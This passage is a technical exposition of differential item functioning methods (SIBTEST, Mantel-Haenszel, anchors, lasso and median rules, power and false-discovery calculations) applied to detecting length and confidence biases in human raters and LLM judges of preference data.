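For the crowd's response, this is 0.5 + 0.6 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.2, and for the experts' response it is −0.2. If raters accept a response of quality 0 half the time, the crowd accepts its response 55% of the time and the experts accept theirs 45% of the time. The crowd looks 0.4 logits more lenient, although the two responses have the same grade and the two groups apply the same standard.

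The false difference is the same at every grade. It equals 1 minus the reliability, multiplied by the difference between the averages:

| Reliability of the grades | False DIF (logits) | Size on the ETS delta scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.65 |

At a reliability of 0.6, the false DIF is almost large enough for category B, which starts at a delta of 1.0. At 0.3, it passes the 1.5 limit for category C. The estimated values would be slightly smaller, because responses with the same grade vary in quality, which shrinks odds ratios. Collecting more votes makes the problem worse, because the error is in the grades and a larger sample only makes the false difference more statistically significant.

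*Type I Error Inflation for Detecting DIF in the Presence of Impact* (DeMars, 2010) describes this inaccurate matching as one of two ways that large group differences can cause false alarms. *Type I error inflation in DIF identification with Mantel-Haenszel* (Magis and De Boeck, 2014) also treats false alarms as a known weakness of methods that match on total scores. But Barth Riley found that methods commonly used with Rasch models were robust. Their false alarm rates generally stayed within 5%, and exceeded it only for a t-test with 500 people per group and a 2.5-logit difference in ability.

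The Rasch model probably explains the disagreement. Wallin and Huang note that under this model, matching on the total score works even when the groups' abilities differ, provided that every item is free of DIF. This is because response quality cancels out once the total is fixed. If exactly one of two raters accepted a response of quality θ, the odds that it was rater 1 are exp(θ − α₁) / exp(θ − α₂) = exp(α₂ − α₁), where α₁ and α₂ are the raters' severities. The cancellation requires equally sensitive raters and a total that includes the rating under test, so it doesn't occur when matching on a specialist's grade.

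### When the problem arises

For preference pairs, the relevant average is the longer answer's lead in quality, which will differ between the groups if the company sends experts the pairs in which the longer answer looks suspicious. If the experts instead get pairs that are closer in quality, the average lead can be zero in both sets, but the experts will seem less sensitive to quality. Suppose the true leads have a standard deviation of 1 logit in the crowd's pairs and 0.5 in the experts' pairs. If the grades are equally noisy in both sets and have a reliability of 0.6 for the crowd's pairs, their reliability for the experts' pairs is only 0.27. A graded lead of 1 logit then corresponds to an expected true lead of 0.6 logits in the crowd's pairs and 0.27 in the experts' pairs, so equally careful experts will look less than half as sensitive as the crowd.

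The best solution is to have both groups judge the same pairs. Each stratum then contains the same pairs for both groups, so mistakes in the grades affect both equally. If the groups have identical habits, they will choose the longer response equally often in every stratum, however poor the grades are. Assigning pairs to groups at random has the same effect on average.

Neither design helps when an analyst compares one group's judgments on two prompt types, because no response belongs to both. If medical responses are 1 logit worse than coding responses on average and the grades have a reliability of 0.6, a rater with a constant standard will seem 0.4 logits stricter on medicine. As with misaligned quality scales, comparing the crowd's change from one prompt type to the other with the experts' change on the same responses removes this false shift.

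### The SIBTEST correction

When the groups have judged different responses, the analyst can try to correct for the unreliable grades. Shealy and Stout (1991), in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, built such a correction into SIBTEST. Applied to accepted and rejected responses, it works as follows:

1. For each group, calculate the expected quality of a response at each grade, using the formula above.
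2. Find the midpoint between the two groups' expected qualities at that grade.
3. Use the neighboring grades to estimate how quickly each group's acceptance rate rises with expected quality.
4. Adjust each group's acceptance rate to what it would be at the midpoint, and take the difference between the groups.
5. Average these differences over all grades, giving more weight to grades with more responses.

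In the example, the expected quality at a grade of 0 is 0.2 for the crowd and −0.2 for the experts, so the midpoint is 0. Near that point, an extra logit of quality raises the acceptance rate by about 25 percentage points. Adjusting to the midpoint therefore lowers the crowd's rate from 55% to 50% and raises the experts' from 45% to 50%, which removes the false difference.

The correction needs an estimate of reliability. The software described in *(Generalized) Simultaneous Item Bias Test (SIBTEST)* applies the correction by default and estimates reliability from how consistently people answer the matching questions. This isn't possible with a single grade per response, so a second specialist would have to independently grade a sample of each group's responses. The correlation between the two sets of grades estimates the reliability of one grade. If the specialists make the same mistakes,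 this estimate will be too high. In the example, using 0.8 instead of the true 0.6 would leave 0.25 of the 0.4 logits uncorrected.

Shealy and Stout tested the procedure on simulated exams of 25 and 40 questions. When one unbiased question was tested and the groups' abilities differed by a standard deviation, SIBTEST wrongly flagged the question in an average of 6% of trials and Mantel-Haenszel in 8%, against a target of 5%. These results are encouraging, but a score on dozens of questions is usually much more reliable than one specialist's grade. The correction also assumes that expected quality rises in a straight line with the grade. *Improved Type I Error Control and Reduced Estimation Bias for DIF Detection* (Jiang and Stout, 1998) reports that the correction still produced many false alarms in a minority of cases, and that a version with two line segments did better when the groups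 clearly differed in ability.

The original procedure is also hard to apply because it matches on the number of correct answers, which has no direct equivalent when different raters vote on different responses. Adaptive tests have a similar problem because each student answers different questions. *Evaluation of the CATSIB DIF Procedure in a Pretest Setting* describes a version for these tests that matches on estimated ability and has its own correction. An analyst could similarly match on quality estimates from a rating model.

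Correcting for random error cannot make a biased matching variable valid. Shealy and Stout assume that some part of the test measures only the intended ability, and they rely mainly on expert opinion or outside data to choose that part. Purification, which removes suspect items from the matching score, helps only if the remaining items are sound.

### Quality with more than one dimension

Even perfectly reliable grades can mislead if they cover only part of quality. Suppose the crowd and the experts judge the same medical pairs, and the analyst matches on accuracy alone. The longer answer is one point clearer on average. Each point of clarity adds 0.8 logits to the crowd's preference for an answer and 0.2 to the experts'. Neither group cares about length itself, but the crowd will favor longer answers by 0.6 logits more than the experts. This is a delta of 1.41, large enough for category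 B.

To separate clarity from length, the analyst can grade clarity as well and add it to the logistic regression. If c is the longer answer's lead in clarity, the model becomes

logit P(Y = 1) = β0 + β1·d + β2·G + β3·d·G + β4·c + β5·c·G

As before, G marks the crowd, and d is the lead in accuracy. The apparent length bias β2 falls to 0, and the crowd gives clarity 0.6 logits more weight per point (β5). Adding c without the product c·G would not solve the problem, because both groups saw the same answers and differ only in how much they value clarity. The data must also include pairs in which the longer answer is not the clearer one. Otherwise, the model cannot separate a preference for length from a preference for clarity. Whether the crowd's extra weight on clarity is legitimate depends on what the ratings are for.

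If the groups judged different pairs, leaving out clarity can create false DIF even when both groups value it equally. Chen and Jin (2018), in *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data*, give a formula for the difference that remains after matching on one dimension. When both dimensions vary equally in the two groups and have the same correlation r, it becomes

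remaining difference in clarity = difference in average clarity − r × difference in average accuracy

Suppose the longer answer's average lead over the shorter one is 0.5 points higher in clarity and 0.5 points lower in accuracy in the crowd's pairs than in the experts' pairs, with r = 0.2. The remaining difference in clarity is 0.5 − 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.6 points. If each point of clarity is worth 1 logit to every rater, the crowd will seem to favor longer answers by about 0.6 logits more than the experts do.

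A single overall grade may not solve this problem, because an accurate but confusing answer can get the same grade as a clear but wrong one. Chen and Jin simulated tests and matched students on 20 questions that measured two skills. When the groups differed in ability and the question under study measured only one skill, matching on the total score produced far too many false alarms, and larger samples made this worse. When each group was stronger in a different skill, it also missed most medium-sized DIF, detecting it at most 27% of the time. Matching on separate scores for the two skills kept false alarms near 5% and detected about 70% of such cases with 1,000 students per group.

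When the studied question measured both skills, matching on either the total score or the two separate scores together worked well, but matching on only one skill produced too many false alarms. A vote for the better of two medical answers usually depends on both accuracy and clarity, so matching on accuracy alone has the same problem.

Separate grades are therefore safer, but they make stratified methods impractical. With three levels each for accuracy, clarity and completeness, a Mantel-Haenszel analysis would need 27 strata, many of them nearly empty. Logistic regression needs only a few more terms for each dimension.

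## Anchors and the bias that all raters share

When groups of raters judge different responses, an item response model needs an anchor, here a prompt type or response that the analyst assumes is free of bias. Without one, the analyst cannot separate a group's leniency from a real difference in the quality of the responses it rated.

### The location shift

Suppose experts rated responses from an old version of an AI system, and crowd workers rated responses from a new version. Both groups covered the same five prompt types. The new version is better by an unknown amount, which is the same for every type. In a Rasch model, the crowd's chance of accepting a response is

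logit P(accept) = θ + d + δ

As before, θ is quality, d is the experts' readiness to accept responses of that prompt type, and δ is the crowd's extra leniency. Now add a constant c to the quality of every response the crowd rated, and subtract c from each of the crowd's five values of δ:

(θ + c) + d + (δ − c) = θ + d + δ

The ratings fit two explanations equally well, because both give every response the same chance of acceptance. Either the AI system improved a little and the crowd is lenient, or the system improved more and the crowd is less lenient, or even strict. Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the two explanations.

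Wallin and Huang show what this does to a five-question test in which three questions have no DIF and the other two have DIF of 0.6 and 0.8 logits. The table below applies their numbers to five prompt types and assumes that the AI system really improved by 0.5 logits. The ratings determine only the total gap in each row, which is the improvement plus the crowd's bias.

| | Total gap | Bias, anchored on coding (correct) | Bias, anchored on medicine |
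|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.5 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Mathematics | 0.5 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Finance | 0.5 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Law | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Medicine | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| *Estimated improvement* | | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Anchoring on medicine sets the crowd's medical bias to zero, so the model treats the whole gap of 1.3 as improvement. The crowd then appears 0.8 logits too strict on the three types it judges soundly, and slightly strict on law, where it is actually lenient.

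Anchoring on coding and medicine together would require the improvement to be both 0.5 and 1.3. The model would fit badly, so the analyst could at least tell that something was wrong, whereas a single bad anchor would not produce this misfit.

If raters are more sensitive to quality on some types than on others, the shift changes each δ by a·c instead of c, where a is the sensitivity for that type. If the two groups can also differ in sensitivity, the anchor must fix the units of the quality scale as well as its zero point.

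The choice of anchor can reverse a study's main conclusion. Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, describe an invented arithmetic test with three questions, taken by pupils at the end of primary school and the start of secondary school. Questions 2 and 3 have the same difficulty relative to each other in both groups, but the difficulty of question 1 relative to them differs between the groups. An analyst could anchor on questions 2 and 3, because they are the larger consistent set, or on question 1, a plain subtraction that curriculum experts expect both groups to find easy. Both analyses fit equally well, but with the same pass mark, half of the second group passes when the anchor is questions 2 and 3, and about 10% passes when it is question 1.

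### A bias that every rater shares

Having everyone rate the same responses solves the problem of comparing groups, but it doesn't reveal a bias that all the raters share.

Suppose three raters score the same medical answers and overrate the confident ones by 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 logits. Many rating models require the interactions between raters and conditions to sum to zero. Such a model would estimate the three biases as −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and would overestimate the quality of every confident medical answer by 0.8 logits. The first rater would appear to underrate confident answers, despite overrating them. If all three raters had a bias of 0.8, the model would estimate each bias as zero.

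The ratings determine the differences between raters, such as the 0.4 logits between the first and the third, and show whether those differences change from one prompt type to another. If none of the three raters favors confidence on coding, the gap between the first and third grows from 0 on coding to 0.4 on medicine. An analyst can detect that change from the ratings, but not the average rise of 0.8 across the three raters.

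Constraints of this kind are routine. For example, the standard model in *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* makes the difficulties of the writing tasks sum to zero. These constraints make the estimates unique, but they provide no evidence that the true average is zero.

Pairwise comparisons have the same problem. Analysts often add a term for length or elaboration to a Bradley–Terry model to estimate and remove the bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone cannot do this when each response has its own quality parameter. A model that gives elaborate answers a bonus of 0.8 logits fits exactly as well as one that sets the bonus to zero and raises the quality of each elaborate answer by 0.8. In 48 sets of verdicts from real LLM judges, changing the assumed bonus and refitting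 the qualities left the fit exactly the same, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

The software still reports a bonus because the model's prior assumptions about quality and bias imply, in effect, that better answers are not also more elaborate. When Xu and colleagues built test data that fit this assumption, the correction raised the share of the best answers that five biased judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries scored by people, longer summaries were in fact better, and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

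The logistic regressions described earlier avoid this problem because their measure of quality comes from specialists rather than from the votes under test. Position bias is also an exception. Cai and colleagues prove that analysts can separate it from quality if, for example, a judge sees the same pair in both orders, because the position changes while the responses stay the same.

Shared bias is a practical concern with LLM judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and that the ten judges together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

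Such errors can also be specific to one kind of response. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), LLM judges agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of ordinary correct answers. The judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so a majority vote would repeat many of them.

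*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same objection to panels of judges, which rely on individual biases canceling out. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) measures each judge's bias as its distance from the average of the other judges. Leaving out the judge's own score makes sense, because including it would shrink every measured bias by 20% in a panel of five. But if all five judges overrate a response by one point, every distance is zero. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, treats shared bias and a correct label as competing explanations for agreement and updates both as judgments come in.

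### Choosing the scale from the data

When analysts don't know which prompt types can serve as anchors, they can use the pattern of gaps to choose a scale. Every method for doing this replaces the anchor with an assumption about how bias is distributed.

The simplest rule is to assume that the biases average zero. In the five-type example, the average gap is 0.78 logits, so the estimated improvement is 0.78 instead of the true 0.5. The three sound types each get a false bias of −0.28, and the estimated biases on law and medicine shrink to 0.32 and 0.52. *Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) notes that this rule, and the similar one of testing each item against all the others, produce many false alarms when biases don't cancel.

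Purification starts from a rule like this and removes suspicious types step by step. Medicine has the largest apparent bias, so the analyst drops it from the anchor first. The average gap of the other four types is 0.65, which leaves law with an apparent bias of 0.45. Dropping law as well gives the correct average of 0.5.

This works only if the first step identifies the right types. Dropping every type with an apparent bias above 0.25 in either direction would have removed all five. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) warn in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that biased items can mask each other's bias and make unbiased ones look biased, and that the usual significance tests may then be unreliable because the anchor was chosen using the same data.

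The lasso avoids this sequence of decisions by estimating all the biases at once, with a penalty on their total size. It minimizes

−log-likelihood + λ × (sum of the absolute values of δ)

The penalty shrinks small bias estimates to exactly zero, and the types with zero estimates then act as the anchor. A larger λ sets more of them to zero. The method assumes that most types are unbiased. It also underestimates the biases it finds, gives no valid p-values, and can depend heavily on the choice of λ.

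The lasso can work well when its assumption holds. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (Wallin, Chen and Moustaki, 2023) used it on a university test in which some students had run out of time before the last questions. The method had to find both the rushed students and the affected questions. Its results agreed with an earlier study that had used a second form of the test, with the same questions placed nearer the start.

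Chen and colleagues use a related rule with no λ to choose. They fit the model with any anchor, even a bad one, then shift the scale to minimize the sum of the absolute biases. In a Rasch model, this means subtracting the median. If the first fit used medicine as the anchor, the estimates are −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. Their median is −0.8, and subtracting it gives 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, which are the true biases. Unlike the lasso, the method provides valid confidence intervals and p-values if its assumption holds.

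The median rule works in a Rasch model if more than half of the types are sound. It can also work with fewer if the biases point in opposite directions. For example, the median of −0.6, −0.5, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 is 0, though only one type is sound.

Robust scaling treats biased types as outliers and gives them less weight, so its estimate of the shift between the groups comes mainly from the types whose gaps agree. Strobl and colleagues similarly use the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, to choose the shift at which a few items have most of the DIF. In the example, the index is 0.63 at the correct shift and 0.34 with medicine as the anchor.

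Item-pair methods compare two types instead of estimating the bias of a single type. Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, define DIF as a change in the relative difficulty of two items. The bias on medicine minus the bias on coding is 0.8 with either anchor in the table, because the shift c cancels. The earlier contrast of 0.81 logits between the crowd's length bias on medicine and on coding is one such comparison.

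Bechger and colleagues tried this approach on 15 questions from an intelligence test, which one group of 12-year-olds took on a computer and another on paper. About 22% of the pairwise comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and the questions seemed to form three clusters. Relative difficulty within each cluster was stable across the two groups, but the data could not show which cluster, if any, the switch to a computer had not affected. Similarly, a difference between medicine and coding may come from bias in either, and two types with the same bias show no difference.

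### When most prompt types are affected

Suppose the crowd is also lenient on finance, so that three types out of five are affected:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Finance | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bias | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Bias under the median rule | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The median is now 0.6, so the rule treats finance as unbiased and reports almost no bias on law and medicine. It also makes the crowd look too strict on coding and mathematics, where its judgments are sound. Larger samples would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them. If the crowd were 0.8 logits too lenient on all five types, the rule would report no bias anywhere.

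The rule can fail even when most types are sound, because types on which raters are more sensitive to quality get more weight. In the original example, if raters were twice as sensitive on law and medicine as on the three sound types, those two would outweigh the three. Chen and colleagues show that when the highest sensitivity is twice the lowest, the rule is certain to work only if more than two-thirds of the types are sound.

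The Gini index also leads to the wrong shift here, where it peaks at 0.50, but its graph has a second peak of 0.44 at the right shift. An analyst who saw both peaks would know that the data allow two quite different explanations, and would need other evidence to choose between them.

Strobl and colleagues point out that nobody can test from the data whether most items are sound. They consider it plausible that most are in many educational tests, because content experts put so much work into the questions. It is less plausible for prompt types, which nobody has screened for rater bias. Raters who trust confident language could be too lenient on every subject they can't check themselves, which could easily be most subjects.

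### Anchors for preference data

It is therefore safer to use anchors whose quality is known independently of the ratings, such as prompts with checkable answers, planted pairs and responses scored by experts.

Checkable answers are the most objective anchors. If raters often choose a long program that fails its tests over a short one that passes, they are making mistakes, even if they all agree. But most checkable prompts concern coding or mathematics, and anchoring on them supports claims about medicine only with further assumptions. In the five-type example, anchoring on coding gave the right estimate of the medical bias because the AI system had improved equally on coding and medicine. The ratings would have been identical if the system had improved by 0.5 logits on coding and 1.3 on medicine and the crowd had no medical bias.

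A coding anchor does not help detect a bias that all raters share in medicine. The model can raise the quality of every confident medical answer by 0.8 logits and remove the bias without changing the coding results. Humphry and Montuoro propose checking one part of a test against ability estimated from a wider set of questions. An analyst could similarly compare an AI system's medical ratings with its ratings on all prompts, but unusually high medical ratings could still mean that the system is good at medicine.

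Planted pairs avoid this difficulty because a project can make them for any prompt type. For example, an editor copies a sound medical answer but puts in a wrong dose, so the project knows which answer is better. If the editor also writes a short and a long version of each answer, the analyst can measure length bias. Let d be the quality lost through the wrong dose and δ the bonus for length. The correct answer's lead is d − δ when the wrong answer is longer and d + δ when the correct answer is longer.

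Suppose the correct answer wins 60% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, or 0.41 and 2.20 logits. Half the difference is δ = 0.90, and the average is d = 1.30. This assumes that the extra text adds nothing useful and that the mistake is equally serious in both versions.

Xu and colleagues tested a version of this idea without planting mistakes. They presented the same content in a terse version and an elaborated one, and treated the two as equal in quality. This made the bias measurable in every set of verdicts, and the evidence grew with the number of items. The choice of edit also mattered in their probes. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content but penalized obvious padding, so a project that planted only padded answers would have concluded that this judge disliked length.

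Planted pairs in medicine support claims about medicine if the edits resemble the differences between real answers, but they provide little evidence about other subjects. On one adversarial part of LLMBar, a human-labeled benchmark, a correction for length and format raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the labels from 58% to 86%. On the natural part, where length was a fair sign of quality, the correction changed agreement from 94% to 93%. It could distinguish the two cases because it was fitted to the human labels.

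Xu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the correction for each combination of judge, feature and task on a few trusted comparisons, and applying it only if agreement with them does not fall. With at least ten such comparisons, this check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. But with 40 comparisons it approved only 59% of the corrections that would have helped.

Expert-scored responses are often the only anchor for open-ended medical advice, even though experts have their own biases and the matching problems described earlier still apply. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share. That set should include enough medical examples to analyze separately, because a random sample of the data in the opening case would be 90% coding.

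Some models automatically apply expert or human judgments from some prompt types to others. Cai and colleagues assume that human preferences are a weighted combination of patterns found among LLM judges, so a few human votes can set the weights for all items, including those no person has judged. If one pattern reflects accuracy and another reflects tone, votes on coding prompts would determine how much tone counts on medical prompts. That is reasonable only if people weigh accuracy and tone the same way on both subjects, which is what a test for context-specific bias is meant to check.

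## Simulation evidence on sample size, sparse ratings and false alarms

Researchers use simulations to count the biases a method misses, because real datasets do not record which prompt types raters are biased on. They generate ratings from a model, add a known bias to some items and apply the method. Repeating this many times gives the false-alarm rate, which is the share of unbiased items the method flags, and the power, which is the share of biased items it finds.

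Both rates depend on the model that generated the ratings. Cichrová and colleagues simulated 1,008 combinations of conditions 1,000 times each, always with 5% or 10% of the questions biased. The simulated students answered independently and took at least 20 questions each. Preference data rarely meet these assumptions, so error rates will usually be higher there.

### Samples of a few hundred

In *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, Lin and Steedle tested the Mantel-Haenszel procedure for ACT, an American admissions test. They compared a reference group of 500 simulated students with a focal group of 100, 200 or 300, under 243 combinations of conditions with 100 repetitions each. False alarms stayed at or below the expected 5%, even when the groups' average abilities differed by a standard deviation. When 10% of the questions were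 half a unit harder or easier for one group, the procedure detected between 56% and 81% of them. It detected more with a focal group of 200 than with one of 300, surprisingly, since a larger sample should help.

Lin and Steedle also examined 10,204 real questions that ACT was trying out. About 6% were flagged when men were compared with women, and about the same share when white students were compared with minority students. Reviewers almost never found a reason for such flags, and Lin and Steedle warn that most of the flags could be due to chance.

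The simulations allow a rough estimate of how many flags are false. Suppose the procedure flags 4% of unbiased questions and 70% of biased ones. If it flags 6% of all questions, then about 3% of the questions are biased and 65 of every 100 flags are false. If it flags only 3% of unbiased questions and the other two figures stay the same, 48 of every 100 flags are false. In either case, a project that finds only slightly more flags than chance would produce shouldn't retrain its raters because of one flag.

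ACT requires at least 200 students per group and 500 in total. Zwick concluded that ETS could probably relax its minimum sample sizes if it improved its flagging rules, and that better rules for combining data from several test dates would allow more analyses. A company could similarly pool several months of veterinary judgments if its raters and guidelines stayed the same.

Zwick also found that purification improves detection when most of the bias runs in one direction, but can reduce detection when the biases balance out. She advises using purification when nothing is known about the likely pattern of bias.

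### Very large and unequal groups

LLM judges can cheaply produce tens of thousands of verdicts, but large samples cause a different problem. In *Differential item functioning analysis in large scale assessments*, Calderón, Rodríguez and Cervantes (2026) simulated a Colombian school-leaving exam with up to 40,000 students per group. They tested Mantel-Haenszel and NCDIF, an index based on the squared gap between two groups' response curves.

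Across all conditions, the Mantel-Haenszel test was significant for about 13% of the questions without DIF, but only 0.7% also had a delta above 1.0, the lower limit for moderate DIF. Requiring both significance and this minimum size brought false alarms close to zero in every condition except some Mantel-Haenszel comparisons in which the groups' abilities differed by 0.8 standard deviations. Only about 1 in 20,000 questions without DIF met both requirements on both methods.

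Small matching errors can explain why sample size matters so much here. Suppose imperfect matching creates a false difference of 0.05 logits. With 1,500 judgments per group, the standard error is about 0.07 logits and the difference goes undetected. With 40,000 per group, the standard error is 0.014, so the same difference is 3.5 standard errors from zero, although its delta is only 0.12.

Very unequal group sizes caused less trouble. Comparing 1,500 students with 40,000 gave about the same false-alarm rate and power as comparing 1,500 with 1,500, so Calderón and colleagues saw no reason to discard data from the larger group. A company with 1,500 expert judgments and 40,000 crowd judgments can likewise keep them all, though the smaller group will limit the precision of the comparison.

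### How many judgments an odds ratio of 1.5 requires

Suppose experts pick the longer answer in 50% of equally good pairs. An odds ratio of 1.5 then means the crowd picks it 60% of the time, a gap of 0.405 logits. That gap equals 0.95 on the ETS delta scale, just below the threshold for moderate DIF.

With n judgments per group, the squared standard error of the gap is

1/(n × 0.5 × 0.5) + 1/(n × 0.6 × 0.4) = 8.17/n

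For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true gap must be 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). The standard error must be 0.405 / 2.80 = 0.145, which requires n = 8.17 / 0.145² ≈ 390 judgments per group. If the experts picked the longer answer 80% of the time instead of 50%, the requirement would rise to about 690, because each judgment gives less information about the odds when the rate is near 0% or 100%.

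*Differential Item Functioning DIF Sample Size Nomogram*, a chart for Rasch analysts, implies a lower figure of about 165 per group. It gives the sample size at which an estimated gap of 0.405 would be significant. If the true gap is 0.405, the estimate will fall below it about half the time, so a study of that size would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the bias.

Detecting a context-specific bias takes more data. To detect a ratio of 1.5 between the medical and coding odds ratios, a project needs about 770 judgments per group on each prompt type, or about 3,100 in total. If it already has 4,000 coding judgments from each group, it needs about 430 medical judgments per group.

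These figures assume independent judgments. If each rater makes 15 judgments and two judgments by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the 390 judgments needed per group become about 940, which takes 63 raters. With that correlation, 20 raters never provide more information than 200 independent judgments, however many pairs they judge.

If each pair gets one crowd rating and one expert rating, only the pairs on which the two ratings differ help detect bias. Detecting an odds ratio of 1.5 then takes about 194 such pairs, or about 485 pairs in total if the ratings differ 40% of the time.

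### Testing 20 judges on 50 prompt types

Testing each of 20 LLM judges on each of 50 prompt types means 1,000 tests. At the 5% level, about 50 will be significant even if no judge has any bias.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 combinations are truly biased, and each test has 80% power. The analyst can expect 40 true flags and about 48 false ones, so more than half of the flags will be wrong. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. This almost eliminates false flags, but the tests then miss most of the real biases.

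False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of flags that are false. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth smallest with a limit of 0.05 × k / 1,000, which is 0.00075 for the 15th. The analyst then finds the largest p-value that is below its limit and flags that test and every test with a smaller p-value.

The table gives the expected results if the tests are independent:

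| Rule | True flags | False flags | True flags, twice the data | False flags, twice the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level for each test | 40 | 48 | 49 | 48 |
| False discoveries limited to 20% | 27 | 6 | 46 | 11 |
| False discoveries limited to 5% | 14 | 1 | 41 | 2 |
| Bonferroni | 5 | 0 | 23 | 0 |

The 20% limit is reasonable if a flag only leads to a closer look at the judge's verdicts. A project that discards judgments automatically should use the 5% limit and collect more data. An analyst can also simulate a planned design to estimate its power. *Gaining Insights into Group-Level Course Difficulty via Differential Course Functioning* (2024) applied DIF methods to university courses and combined the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with simulations of groups of 50 to 550 students.

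Shrinkage uses the other tests to decide how far to believe each estimate. Zwick, Thayer and Lewis (1997), in *An Investigation of the Validity of an Empirical Bayes Approach*, developed a version for Mantel-Haenszel results. It assumes that the true deltas follow a normal distribution, whose spread the analyst estimates from the data. If the distribution has a mean of zero, the formula is

shrunken delta = estimated delta × (true variance) / (true variance + squared standard error)

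Suppose the true deltas have a standard deviation of 0.5, and two judges both have an estimated delta of 1.6 on medicine. One judge has about 70 judgments in each group being compared and a standard error of 0.8. The other has about 1,100 per group and a standard error of 0.2. The first judge's estimate shrinks to 0.45 and the second's to 1.38.

The method also gives the probability that the true delta is in each size range:

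| | Below 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.5 | Above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 judgments per group | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1,100 judgments per group | 2% | 72% | 26% |

If none of the 1,000 combinations were biased, the estimates would vary about as much as sampling error alone predicts. The estimated variance of the true biases would be close to zero, so the estimates behind the 50 false flags would shrink almost to zero. However, the method assumes that the true biases are normally distributed. If most judges have no bias and a few have a large one, it will shrink the few real biases too much.

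### One or two ratings per response

Most scoring projects can collect only one or two ratings per response. Wind and Ge (2021), in *Detecting Rater Biases in Sparse Rater-Mediated Assessment Networks*, tested indicators of differential rater functioning (DRF) under such designs, with different types and amounts of overlap between raters. They found that the indicators can detect DRF in sparse data, but their sensitivity varies with the design. A failure to find bias is therefore little evidence that raters are unbiased unless the analyst knows how sensitive the indicators are under that design.

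Overall severity is easier to detect than DRF because each DRF estimate uses only part of a rater's work. If a rater accepts or rejects 100 responses, 10 of them medical, the standard error is about 0.2 logits for overall severity and 0.63 for severity on medical responses. Stafford, Wolfe and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Rater Effects under Rating Designs with Varying Levels of Missingness*, found that missing ratings had a negligible effect on detecting severe raters and those who overuse middle scores.

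Wind and Jones (2019), in *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects*, compared three incomplete designs and found that sensitivity to rater effects depended on the proportion of raters who showed the effect, the kind of effect and the design.

Sparse data can also worsen artificial DRF. *A sequential approach to detecting differential rater functioning* (Wind, 2023) describes the step-by-step remedy mentioned earlier, which is broadly to deal with the largest discrepancy first and then re-estimate the rest. For example, suppose a rater scores equal numbers of responses on five prompt types and is 1 logit too lenient on medicine alone. Measured against the rater's average, the rater appears 0.8 logits too lenient on medicine and 0.2 logits too strict on each of the other four types. Estimating medicine separately removes the false strictness on the other four.

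In Wind's simulations, the sequential method was more accurate across various rating designs. On a real writing assessment, it changed the conclusions about which raters showed DRF.

### Linkage

Raters can be compared only if their judgments are linked. If a crowd rater and an expert score entirely different medical responses, the gap in their severity is unknown because of the location shift described earlier. Winsteps' Facets manual page *Subset connectedness* explains that the program still prints estimates in this situation, but that only those within the same connected subset are comparable.

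If rater A shares responses with B, and B shares others with C, the analyst can compare A with C indirectly through B. But the error grows with each link. If each link has a standard error of 0.3 logits, the comparison has a standard error of 0.42 across two links and 0.95 across ten.

Even with shared responses, if one set of responses always gets higher scores than another, the ratings show which set is better but not by how much. The manual therefore requires some overlap, with each of two responses sometimes scoring higher than the other, directly or through a chain of other responses.

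An analyst needs shared medical responses to compare raters' severity on medicine. Shared coding responses connect the dataset as a whole, but they can't show whether a crowd gave higher medical ratings because it was more lenient on medicine or because its medical responses were better. A similar rule applies to preference pairs when the analyst records each choice as a vote for the longer or shorter answer and estimates each rater's length bias instead of severity. Without a separate measure of quality, two raters' length biases on medicine are comparable only if they judged some of the same medical pairs or are linked through other raters who did.

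A connected dataset can therefore become disconnected when an analyst uses only part of it. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analyzed 142,030 marks from a British medical exam, and the full dataset was connected. The marks from sittings 8 and 9 alone split into 19 unconnected subsets, although those from sittings 1 and 9 stayed connected. Marks from a single station, one of the exam's separate tasks, were also disconnected.

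The simplest way to link raters is to give them all some of the same work. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, all the raters in a scoring session for a spoken English test scored six benchmark tapes in addition to their usual ones. Six shared medical pairs could connect every rater in a preference project, but comparing two raters on those pairs alone would give a standard error of more than a logit.

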